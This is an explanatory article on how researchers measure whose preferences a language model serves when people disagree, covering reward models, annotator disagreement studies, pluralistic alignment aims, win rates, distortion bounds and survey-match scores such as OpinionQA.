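# Measuring whose preferences an AI model serves when people disagree

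## What does it mean to ask whose preferences a model serves?

A large language model is a program that answers requests in text. Its developers ask people which possible answers they prefer, train the model to produce more of what those people liked, and later use the same kind of judgments to test the result. People often disagree about which answer is better, so developers must also decide whose judgments count and how to combine them. Researchers have proposed several measures of how well a model serves people who disagree. These include how often people choose its answers over another model's, how closely its answers to survey questions match a population's, how many of the population's views an answer covers, and how satisfied the worst-served group is.

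### How judgments become a training signal

Most developers use some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt (the text that a user sends). OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate a given answer to a prompt. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on further prompts to produce answers that the reward model scored more highly.

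The people who judge answers, called annotators, usually do so by pairwise vote, picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgments. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Meta gathered more than a million such votes to train the reward models for *Llama 2* (2023).

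The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes several ways to collect preference data. Annotators often mark how much better the preferred answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. Some annotators rate one answer at a time from 1 to 5. Chat products collect thumbs up and thumbs down, and Arena, a public website, lets visitors vote between two models' answers. An AI judge, a language model that rates answers in place of people, costs far less than any of these. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the work AI judges now do for the latest models. But Lambert reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses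 human raters much as Google does.

Many reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that an annotator prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each response a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' votes as probable as possible. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A and all 100 votes go into training, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41, and the reward model still predicts a 60 percent chance for A.

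The gap between the scores still reflects the split at this point, but two common practices erase it. Developers who have several votes on a pair often keep only the majority's choice, so the data show A winning with no votes for B. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards whichever answer scores higher, whether the gap is 0.41 or 4. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which weakens the push but doesn't change its direction. The 40 people who preferred B can end up with very little influence on what the model writes.

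Many datasets don't record disagreement between people. To save money, OpenAI had most of the InstructGPT comparisons judged by only one contractor each. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

### Why annotators disagree

Studying disagreement requires data that record each annotator's judgment separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained these individual judgments for two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators per pair. They called a pair divided if annotators favoured opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

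They then read samples of the divided pairs and identified ten sources of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. The percentages below are shares of divided pairs. They add up to more than 100 because one disagreement can have several sources.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
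| Style | Format (lists, headings, paragraphs) | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and garbled output | 14% | 24% |

In one ordinary case, two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One wrote 356 words and the other 53, and annotators split over the length. In another case, the request was to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One model described itself as robust and scalable, while another printed a database command line and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the request. Sorting the disagreements took judgment. Three of the researchers labelled the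 same samples and reached only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the share in each category is approximate. Still, mistakes in the answers played a part in at most a quarter of the pairs that divided annotators, so it is hard to dismiss the disagreement as carelessness.

Zhang and colleagues next tested how reward models score divided pairs. A reward model that captured the division would give the two answers similar scores, so the researchers tried to identify strongly divided pairs by looking for small gaps. Eight combinations of conventional reward model and dataset came out between 0.40 and 0.49, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The size of the gap did not distinguish a unanimous preference from a bare majority. This held even for reward models trained on every individual vote, although in principle those votes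 contain the split, as in the 60–40 calculation above.

AI judges behaved in much the same way. On MultiPref, a judge given widely used instructions picked a winner in 73.1 percent of the pairs on which people agreed and 73.8 percent of those on which they disagreed. Reward models that predict the spread of opinion as well as the average were somewhat better at detecting disagreement, scoring 0.55 to 0.65, and one of these designs predicted annotators' choices as well as conventional reward models did. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this line of work.

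### Values, tastes and unclear questions

How to resolve a disagreement depends on its cause. A developer can let users choose short or long answers, and a model can ask what the user who wrote the PostgreSQL prompt meant. Another prompt in MultiPref is about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Disagreement over whether a model should describe them is harder to resolve, because annotators can understand the question and still disagree about what is right.

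Disagreements of that last kind are a minority in the table, but their share depends heavily on which prompts and answers people see. Safety accounts for 16 percent of the divided pairs in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2, probably because some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection about harmful requests. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used everyday prompts and varied the answers. They surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. For each prompt, people chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to differ in values. A message about coping with a loss might get a religious reply or a secular one. In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced answers but varied widely on either side of them. The English answers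 of 21 language models clustered at the secular and individualist end, and matched the preferences of only 41 percent of the people.

The researchers picked the answers for their contrast, so the study does not measure how often values divide people in ordinary use. It also shows that ordinary preference data can miss some preferences, because people can vote only for the answers they are offered. When the researchers drew four answers from one model, as developers often do before a vote, 60 to 80 percent of the sets contained no answer with traditional values, or none that put security first.

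Some judgments may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion about, or make up an opinion on the spot. They also point to criteria that mean different things to different annotators. "Helpful" may mean informative to one, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If all three would agree once someone explained the criterion, the developer should fix the instructions rather than build a separate model for each of them. These problems can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

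*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistent people's preferences are by asking ten people to vote again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 73.9 percent of the time where they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that annotators disagree with each other partly because each person's own judgments vary.

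These sources of disagreement also mix. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous sentence differently, so an unclear prompt can produce what looks like a disagreement between groups. A measure that treats every dissenting vote as a view to represent will therefore count some misreadings and mistakes along with people's values.

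### Three things a model could do about it

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that current training fits models to an "average" human preference and treats the variation around it as noise, even when people really disagree. They define three other aims.

When no answer is plainly correct, a model can present all the reasonable ones. Sorensen and colleagues call this aim Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include, and a careless decision makes fringe claims seem equal to well-supported ones.

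A model can instead answer from a stated perspective, such as that of a particular value, school of thought or group. The test is how faithfully its answers follow that perspective. This suits people who want a model to fit their own outlook, but it also invites stereotypes, since a label as broad as nationality is weak evidence of what any one person thinks.

The remaining aim is to match a population's frequencies, so that the model gives each answer as often as people in the population would. A researcher testing a survey on a model before paying for human respondents needs this, but a company running customer support probably does not want answers that vary at random. A model that matches frequencies will also repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, unless the developer rules that opinion out.

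Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model meant to cover the views would set out the cases for expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping things as they are. A model told to put access for people with limited mobility first would reason from that priority. A model meant to match a population that splits 50, 30 and 20 percent would give the three answers in those proportions. A model can meet one of these aims without meeting the others, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to meet them all.

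### Whose judgments define success

Wu and Bodhwani add a second question that none of the three aims settles, which is whose judgments define success. These people are the measure's reference population, and they can be an aggregate population taken as a whole, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age band or a religious community. The choice matters even within a single survey. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A model that predicts 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second gets the overall figure of 50 percent exactly right but both groups badly wrong. Measuring smaller groups exposes errors of this kind, but each group has fewer respondents, so the estimates are less reliable.

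Researchers have studied some combinations of aim and reference population more than others. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that stated both. Four of those studies examined whether a model covers the reasonable views, all for an aggregate population rather than a particular country or subgroup.

When a developer names no reference population, its annotators become that population by default. The contractors who annotated data for InstructGPT were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues disclosed this and did not claim that these were the right people to decide. By contrast, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis which found that reports on major models after 2022 contain almost no information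 about who the annotators were.

Hiring different people changes the verdicts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the judgments of ordinary crowdworkers in MultiPref with those of screened experts on the same pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups still chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. The overall ranking of the six models in the dataset was the same using either group's judgments, so these differences can't be seen from the ranking alone. Across the whole dataset, the two experts on a pair disagreed with each other about half the time.

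### Three models and a hundred people

An invented example will help to compare the measures. In a reference population of 100 people, 60 hold view A on a question of values, 30 hold view B and 10 hold view C. Each person asks the same three models the question, and the models receive no information about who is asking.

- Model 1 always gives view A.
- Model 2 gives one view at a time, chosen at random: A with a chance of 60 percent, B with 30 percent and C with 10 percent.
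- Model 3 sets out all three views every time.

A person's satisfaction is 1 if the answer gives only their own view, 0 if it gives only another view, and 0.6 if it sets out all three. The 0.6 is an assumed value, based on the idea that people would most like to see their view alone but would rather see it among others than not at all. Real people may differ on this, and a different number could change some of the results.

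Training towards the majority's choice tends to produce Model 1. Model 2 meets the aim of matching frequencies exactly, and Model 3 meets the aim of covering the views. The measures in the following sections rank the three models differently, even though the people, their views and the answers stay the same.

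## What do pairwise votes and win rates leave out?

The win rate is the default measure for a model trained on human judgments. A tester collects pairwise votes between the model's answers and another model's, and reports the share that the model wins. Written out, it is an average over prompts x, over the answers y that the model gives, and over the answers z that its opponent gives:

win rate = average of P(annotator prefers y to z, given x)

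Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make the best case for the win rate. They argue that a score should meet two requirements. For one prompt and one pair of answers, it should rise with the probability that annotators prefer the model's answer. Across many prompts and answers, it should weight each by how often it occurs. They prove that only the win rate meets both requirements, allowing for a rescaling of the probabilities. Other scores either ignore how often the model writes a given answer or depend on assumptions that may not match how people vote.

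So the win rate is a sound summary of pairwise votes, but the votes themselves may lack information that matters. Among the hundred people in the earlier example, Model 1, which always gives view A, beats Model 3, which sets out all three views, by 60 votes to 40. But Model 1 gives 60 people a satisfaction of 1 and the rest 0, while Model 3 gives everyone 0.6, so by average satisfaction they tie. (Model 2, which picks a view at random, averages 0.46. It loses 57 to 43 against Model 1 and 54 to 46 against Model 3, if ties count as half a vote.)

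Now suppose everyone rates the answer with all three views 0.9 instead. Model 3's average rises to 0.9, but the model still loses 60 to 40. It would lose by the same margin if everyone rated that answer 0.1, because each vote records which answer a person prefers, not how much they prefer it.

### What noisy votes reveal

In practice people do not always vote for the answer they like better, and their inconsistency carries some information about strength of preference. To study this, researchers apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately, instead of using one set of scores for everybody. If u(X) and u(Y) are one person's satisfaction with two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

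P(this person votes for X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(X) − u(Y))))

β sets how closely votes follow people's preferences. At 0 every vote is a coin toss, and at very high values people always vote for their favourite.

Suppose that 60 people rate their satisfaction with answer X at 0.55 and answer Y at 0.45, while 40 people rate X at 0 and Y at 1. If everyone votes for their favourite, X wins 60 to 40, even though its average rating is only 0.33 and Y's is 0.67. A method's distortion is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction it delivers. A perfect method has a distortion of 1, while a method that picks X here has a distortion of about 2.

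| Sharpness β | Chance that one of the 60 votes for X | Chance that one of the 40 votes for X | X's share of all votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 4.6 | 61% | 1% | 37% |
| 10 | 73% | under 0.01% | 44% |
| 50 | 99% | under 0.01% | 60% |

When votes are noisy, the 60 people who slightly prefer X split almost evenly, while most of the 40 who prefer Y vote for it, so Y wins. As votes get sharper, meaning less noisy, even people with a slight preference reliably vote for the option they prefer. X takes the lead at a sharpness of about 16, although everyone is as satisfied with each option as before.

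Real votes seem to be noisy in roughly this way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their earlier choice more often when they had said one answer was much better. But vote share is a poor measure of how much an improvement matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to an answer, correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would vote for either improvement, so the formula assigns them about the same value.

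When most pairs have only one vote, a reward model also has to use votes on other pairs to estimate what share of people prefer each answer. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested how well a popular reward model did this. For 150 pairs, three annotators estimated how many people in ten would prefer each answer. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. Three people's guesses only roughly represent a population's preferences, but the result fits the earlier finding that reward models cannot distinguish pairs that people disagree on from pairs that they agree on.

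### What training learns from a mixed crowd

The votes used to train a reward model usually don't record who cast them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the training data, such as the annotator's identity or how they read the instructions. They proved that, given unlimited votes on evenly sampled pairs, a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average share of votes an answer wins against the other answers.

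The Borda count ranks answers in the same order as average satisfaction if people's departures from the average are distributed the same way for every answer. The two rankings can differ when a minority cares a great deal about one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so their votes train the chatbot to mention it less. This benefits most users slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

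Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking can be wrong even when, for every pair, most votes go to the answer with the higher average satisfaction. They also proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average satisfaction from such votes, however many it has. Their proof assumes that each person always votes for the answer they prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to noisy votes. Noise gave the right winner in the X and Y example, but it does not do so for every population.

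Shirali and colleagues show how this can favour answers that nobody likes much. Three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths, and their scores (on an open-ended scale this time) are as follows:

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
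| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average, but at a sharpness of 1 they win about 50.3 percent of votes against either alternative. With very sharp voting, they would win two thirds. Training would therefore make the model write medium summaries.

The Borda count also depends on which answers appear in the comparisons, because it averages over the opponents each answer faces. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They estimated how much different groups liked each option, then varied how often each option appeared as an opponent. The Borda ranking could change on 306 questions, and the top option on 136. In half of the 306 cases, shifting the distribution of opponents by less than 0.23 in total variation distance was enough to change the ranking (0 means that two distributions are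 identical, 1 that they do not overlap). A developer could therefore change what a model learns by sampling different answers, even if the annotators and their preferences stayed the same.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to annotators. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but the combined data do not show which criterion applied to each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 percent of cases, the one trained on helpfulness in 52.4 percent, and the one trained on both in 25.1 percent. They next trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, and judged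 answers by the bottom of the range. This reduced the rate from 25.1 to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

### Why average satisfaction is the yardstick

All of these results count departures from average satisfaction as errors. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends that choice with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that both individuals' and society's choices between gambles follow the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that society treats people alike and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities, which for a fixed population gives the same order as the average.

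Shirali and colleagues also argue that pairwise votes cannot determine which answer is best for the worst-off person. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a vote depends only on the difference between one person's scores for the two answers. If a person's satisfaction with every answer rises by 0.5, their votes stay the same, but they may no longer be the worst-off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's scores gives the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the votes. Equal weights are the natural choice for a single model that has to serve several types of user without knowing who is asking.

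One objection to the average, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, is that it can be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of rule is a social and political question, and that a policymaker may want to give more weight to disadvantaged people.

### How much satisfaction voting can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) derives limits on how much worse the chosen answer can be when votes fail to identify the one that is best on average. It considers a single prompt with a fixed set of possible answers, and assumes that each person's satisfaction lies between 0 and 1, that everyone votes by the individual Bradley–Terry formula with the same β, and that the number of voters is unlimited. A method's distortion is its worst result across all possible populations under these assumptions.

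When each person votes once and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The limit is about 1.08 when the sharpness, β, is 1, about 5 when it is 10, and about 25 when it is 50. Gölz and colleagues give the example of a person who, choosing between their most and least preferred answers, picks the least preferred 1 percent of the time. That makes β about 4.6 and the limit about 2.34.

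The proof constructs a population whose votes don't reveal the best answer. In one example, with a sharpness of 4.6, about 10.5 percent of people get a satisfaction of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.05 from each of the others. Every pair of answers splits the vote 50–50, so no method can use the votes to identify the special answer better than chance. Yet average satisfaction is about 0.105 for the special answer and about 0.045 for each of the others, a ratio of 2.3. This can happen because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out as the satisfaction gap grows. A gap of 1 is twenty times a gap of 0.05, but it moves a person's chance of voting for the answer they prefer only about nine times as far from 50 percent.

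One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this limit exactly. It looks for a mixture of answers, each given with some probability, that no other mixture beats in a vote. A single answer may not be enough because majority preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Gölz and colleagues show that if one mixture wins at least half the votes against another, its average satisfaction can be lower by at most the factor in the formula. The chosen mixture wins at least half the votes against every other mixture, including the one with the highest average satisfaction, so its own average satisfaction is within that factor of the highest possible.

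Standard training has a weaker guarantee. The answer with the highest Borda count does well against the pool of compared answers, but it may lose a direct vote against the best one. The proof has to compare the winner with the pool and then the pool with the best answer, so the factor applies twice and the upper limit on distortion is the square of the formula, or about 5.5 at a sharpness of 4.6. When voting is very sharp, standard training has a distortion of at least about β for some populations, twice that of Nash learning. The same results hold for direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on votes without a separate reward model.

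These figures assume that training can move the model to any answer, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under a limit on drift, but the distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example that has three possible answers, A, B and C. Nearly all comparisons involve C, a popular answer that the starting model almost never writes. The limit on drift prevents the model from switching to C, which leaves A and B, and training scores these mainly by how often each beats C. A tiny minority loves B, while everyone else mildly likes A and gets nothing from B. The minority's steady votes for B over C can outnumber the majority's occasional votes for A over C, and the trained model then answers with B.

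In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential growth in distortion to a mismatch between the answers people voted on and the answers the starting model writes. They analysed standard training with a cap on the reward model's scores. Without a mismatch, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, distortion also grows with the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two sources give the same answer. Disagreement among users is not enough to cause the exponential growth, so the result matters most to a developer who reuses old votes on other models' answers.

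Similar mathematics applies to public rankings. The voting website Arena fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to everybody's votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that its top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one. Arena also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues found no upper limit on the distortion for some uneven ways of choosing pairs. They did not test whether Arena's actual ranking has this problem.

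Worst-case results don't show how much groups typically lose, and few studies have measured this. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one vote per person, then checked the outcome against ratings they had held back. Under Nash learning, the group that lost most had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best fixed choice for that group would have given it 28 percent more satisfaction. Their own method, which uses each person's group memberships and can serve groups differently, reduced this to 1.08. The loss was well below the theoretical extremes, although choosing among four coffees is much simpler than judging chatbot answers.

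### Asking for more than a vote

A more direct remedy is to ask people how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum argue that even a developer with a single set of preferences needs this information, because models differ on many prompts. If one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another improves the style on two, the second wins two votes out of three. They prove that no algorithm limited to better-or-worse votes can always find the preferred model.

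Five annotators made over 25,000 judgments of how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. The annotators said that each judgment took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than an ordinary vote. Replacing an error code with a full explanation of data structures was valued at 6.34, while replacing an answer with one that was only more formal and informative was valued at 0.13. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on votes, though some advantage is expected because it was trained on the same kind of number it had to predict.

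No money changed hands, and five people are too few to represent a population. Comparing amounts between people is also difficult. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by the spread of that annotator's answers to put everyone on a common scale. This treats all annotators as caring equally overall, so it could erase differences like the one between the 60 people and the 40 in the X and Y example.

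Developers can also record which votes came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that two votes per annotator are enough to estimate how much preferences vary and to correct part of the error. If every pair is judged by someone of each type of annotator, a developer can recover the true average. In a test with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, the reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. The method trains only on votes on which all the types agree, which wastes data. They therefore suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

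### Answers that nobody offered

A better voting method does not help people whose preferred answer is not among the candidates. Suppose that all the candidate answers in the three-model example give view A and differ only in length. The 40 people who hold other views can vote only on length, so the data will show no disagreement about values. Distortion also misses this problem because it compares the chosen answer with the best available one. A method can therefore have a perfect distortion of 1 even when no candidate answer reflects the views of those 40 people.

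In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang and colleagues found that four answers drawn from one model often leave out values that many people hold. On average across the models tested, only 15 percent of these sets of four included an answer with traditional values, and 30 percent included one that put economic and physical security first. Generating the answers with more randomness did not reliably help, because it changes the wording more than the values.

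The proposed remedy, called negatively correlated sampling, is to have the model write all four answers at once, with an instruction to make them "represent diverse values". Each answer then makes similar ones less likely. The shares rose to 60 percent for traditional values and 53 percent for security, although the instruction didn't mention either value.

The choice of candidate answers strongly affected training. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge vote for whichever answer better fitted a given value, such as tradition, and trained models on those votes using four common methods. With ordinary candidates the methods largely failed, even when the answers came from 21 models. After further training on the diverse sets, models beat their original versions in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. Because the same AI judge cast the votes and scored the results, the experiment shows how candidates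 limit what a model can learn, but not that people would prefer the trained models.

Zhang and colleagues then used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries as their survey. For the opening prompt of each conversation, annotators chose among four answers, three written together to be diverse and one ordinary. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44 percent of them. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see directly how opinion splits on them. PRISM, which they consider the most diverse earlier collection, has 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people, with one annotator per prompt.

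In the tests, 40 percent of the diverse sets still had no answer with traditional values. Zhang and colleagues also checked only two broad dimensions of values, taken from an international survey, so a set that covers both could still leave out a view that matters to some voters.

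## How is a model's match to a population's survey answers measured?

Votes between answers can miss views that no candidate answer expresses. Surveys avoid part of this problem, because experts write the options in advance and polling organisations already know how a population divides among them. A model's survey match is how closely its own answers follow that division. Most studies measure it in five steps:

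1. Choose multiple-choice questions from an existing survey, leaving out those that make no sense for a program, such as questions about a person's health.
2. Calculate the share of the reference population that chose each option, giving extra weight to kinds of people who were under-sampled.
3. Obtain the model's share for each option, either from the probabilities it assigns, from many repeated answers, or from a verbalised distribution, in which the model writes down percentages.
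4. Compute a distance between the two sets of shares.
5. Average over all the questions.

### Three ways to compute the distance

Suppose a question has N options. Let p₁ to p_N be the people's shares and m₁ to m_N the model's. The simplest distance is total variation:

total variation = ½ × (|p₁ − m₁| + … + |p_N − m_N|)

Total variation distance is the share of people who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to agree. It ignores how far apart the options are. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which everyone answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" both have a distance of 1, although the first is much closer to what people think.

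When the options have an order, the Wasserstein distance captures this difference. Let P_i be the share of people who chose any of the first i options, and M_i the same for the model. If neighbouring options are one step apart, then

Wasserstein distance = |P₁ − M₁| + |P₂ − M₂| + … + |P_(N−1) − M_(N−1)|

The largest possible value is N − 1, when all the people are at one end of the scale and the model is at the other. Santurkar and colleagues divide by this maximum and subtract from 1, so that a perfect match scores 1. This is the score used in their dataset, OpinionQA:

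OpinionQA score = average over questions of [1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1)]

Other studies use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, a_i = (p_i + m_i)/2:

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ × Σ p_i log₂(p_i / a_i) + ½ × Σ m_i log₂(m_i / a_i)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Like total variation, it ignores the order of the options, so it suits questions with unordered options, such as which of several problems is most serious. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance.

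Suppose that people choose four ordered options 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the time, while a model chooses them 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time, the exact reverse. The running totals are 10, 30 and 60 percent for the people and 40, 70 and 90 percent for the model. The gaps of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to a Wasserstein distance of 1, so the OpinionQA score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The table compares this model with two others, with each distance subtracted from 1 so that higher is better.

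| Model's answers | OpinionQA score | 1 − total variation | 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence | 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed (40, 30, 20, 10) | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Flat (25 each) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Always the most popular option | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

A raw score means little without a baseline. A model that gets everything wrong by reversing the population's answers scores 0.67, and one that spreads its answers evenly whatever the question scores 0.83. Scores based on different distance measures are not comparable either, because the reversed model scores anywhere from 0.60 to 0.85 depending on the measure.

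In the example of three models and a hundred people, the views A, B and C have no order, so total variation is the natural distance to use. Model 1, which always gives view A, is 0.4 from the population, and Model 2, which gives each view as often as people hold it, is at 0. Model 3 sets out all three views every time, so it has no score until a tester forces it to pick one. If it then picked each view equally often, its distance would be 0.27, but this would describe its behaviour under the test rather than the answers its users receive.

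### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew polls of Americans, with separate results for 60 demographic groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. As a baseline, they compared each group's answers with those of the whole US population. Even the least typical group matched the population better than any model did. Most models were about as far from the population as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

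The answers of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback had moved towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The newest of these models, text-davinci-003, scored 0.72 for its match with liberals and 0.66 for its match with people who call themselves very conservative. It typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, such as approval of President Biden, so it reproduced the most common answer among liberals but not the disagreement among them. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly. Steering a model, which means telling it to answer as a member of a particular group, usually raised its score a little, but the gaps between groups remained.

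Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, an academic survey of people's beliefs in dozens of countries. They scored one Anthropic model's similarity to each country as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and that country's. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When the researchers asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers were not closest to those of people who speak that language.

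Asking the model how someone from a particular country would answer brought its answers closer to that country's on average, but could exaggerate that country's views. About 31 percent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42 percent said it is acceptable. The model chose "unacceptable" 0.8 percent of the time by default and 73.9 percent of the time when asked how a Russian would answer. It chose "acceptable" 0.5 percent of the time.

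### Why some groups look better matched than others

A model can seem to favour a group because that group's answers are evenly split. Suppose one group splits 55 to 45 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 95 to 5. A model that chooses yes or no with equal probability is 0.05 away from the first group and 0.45 away from the second, although it has no information about either.

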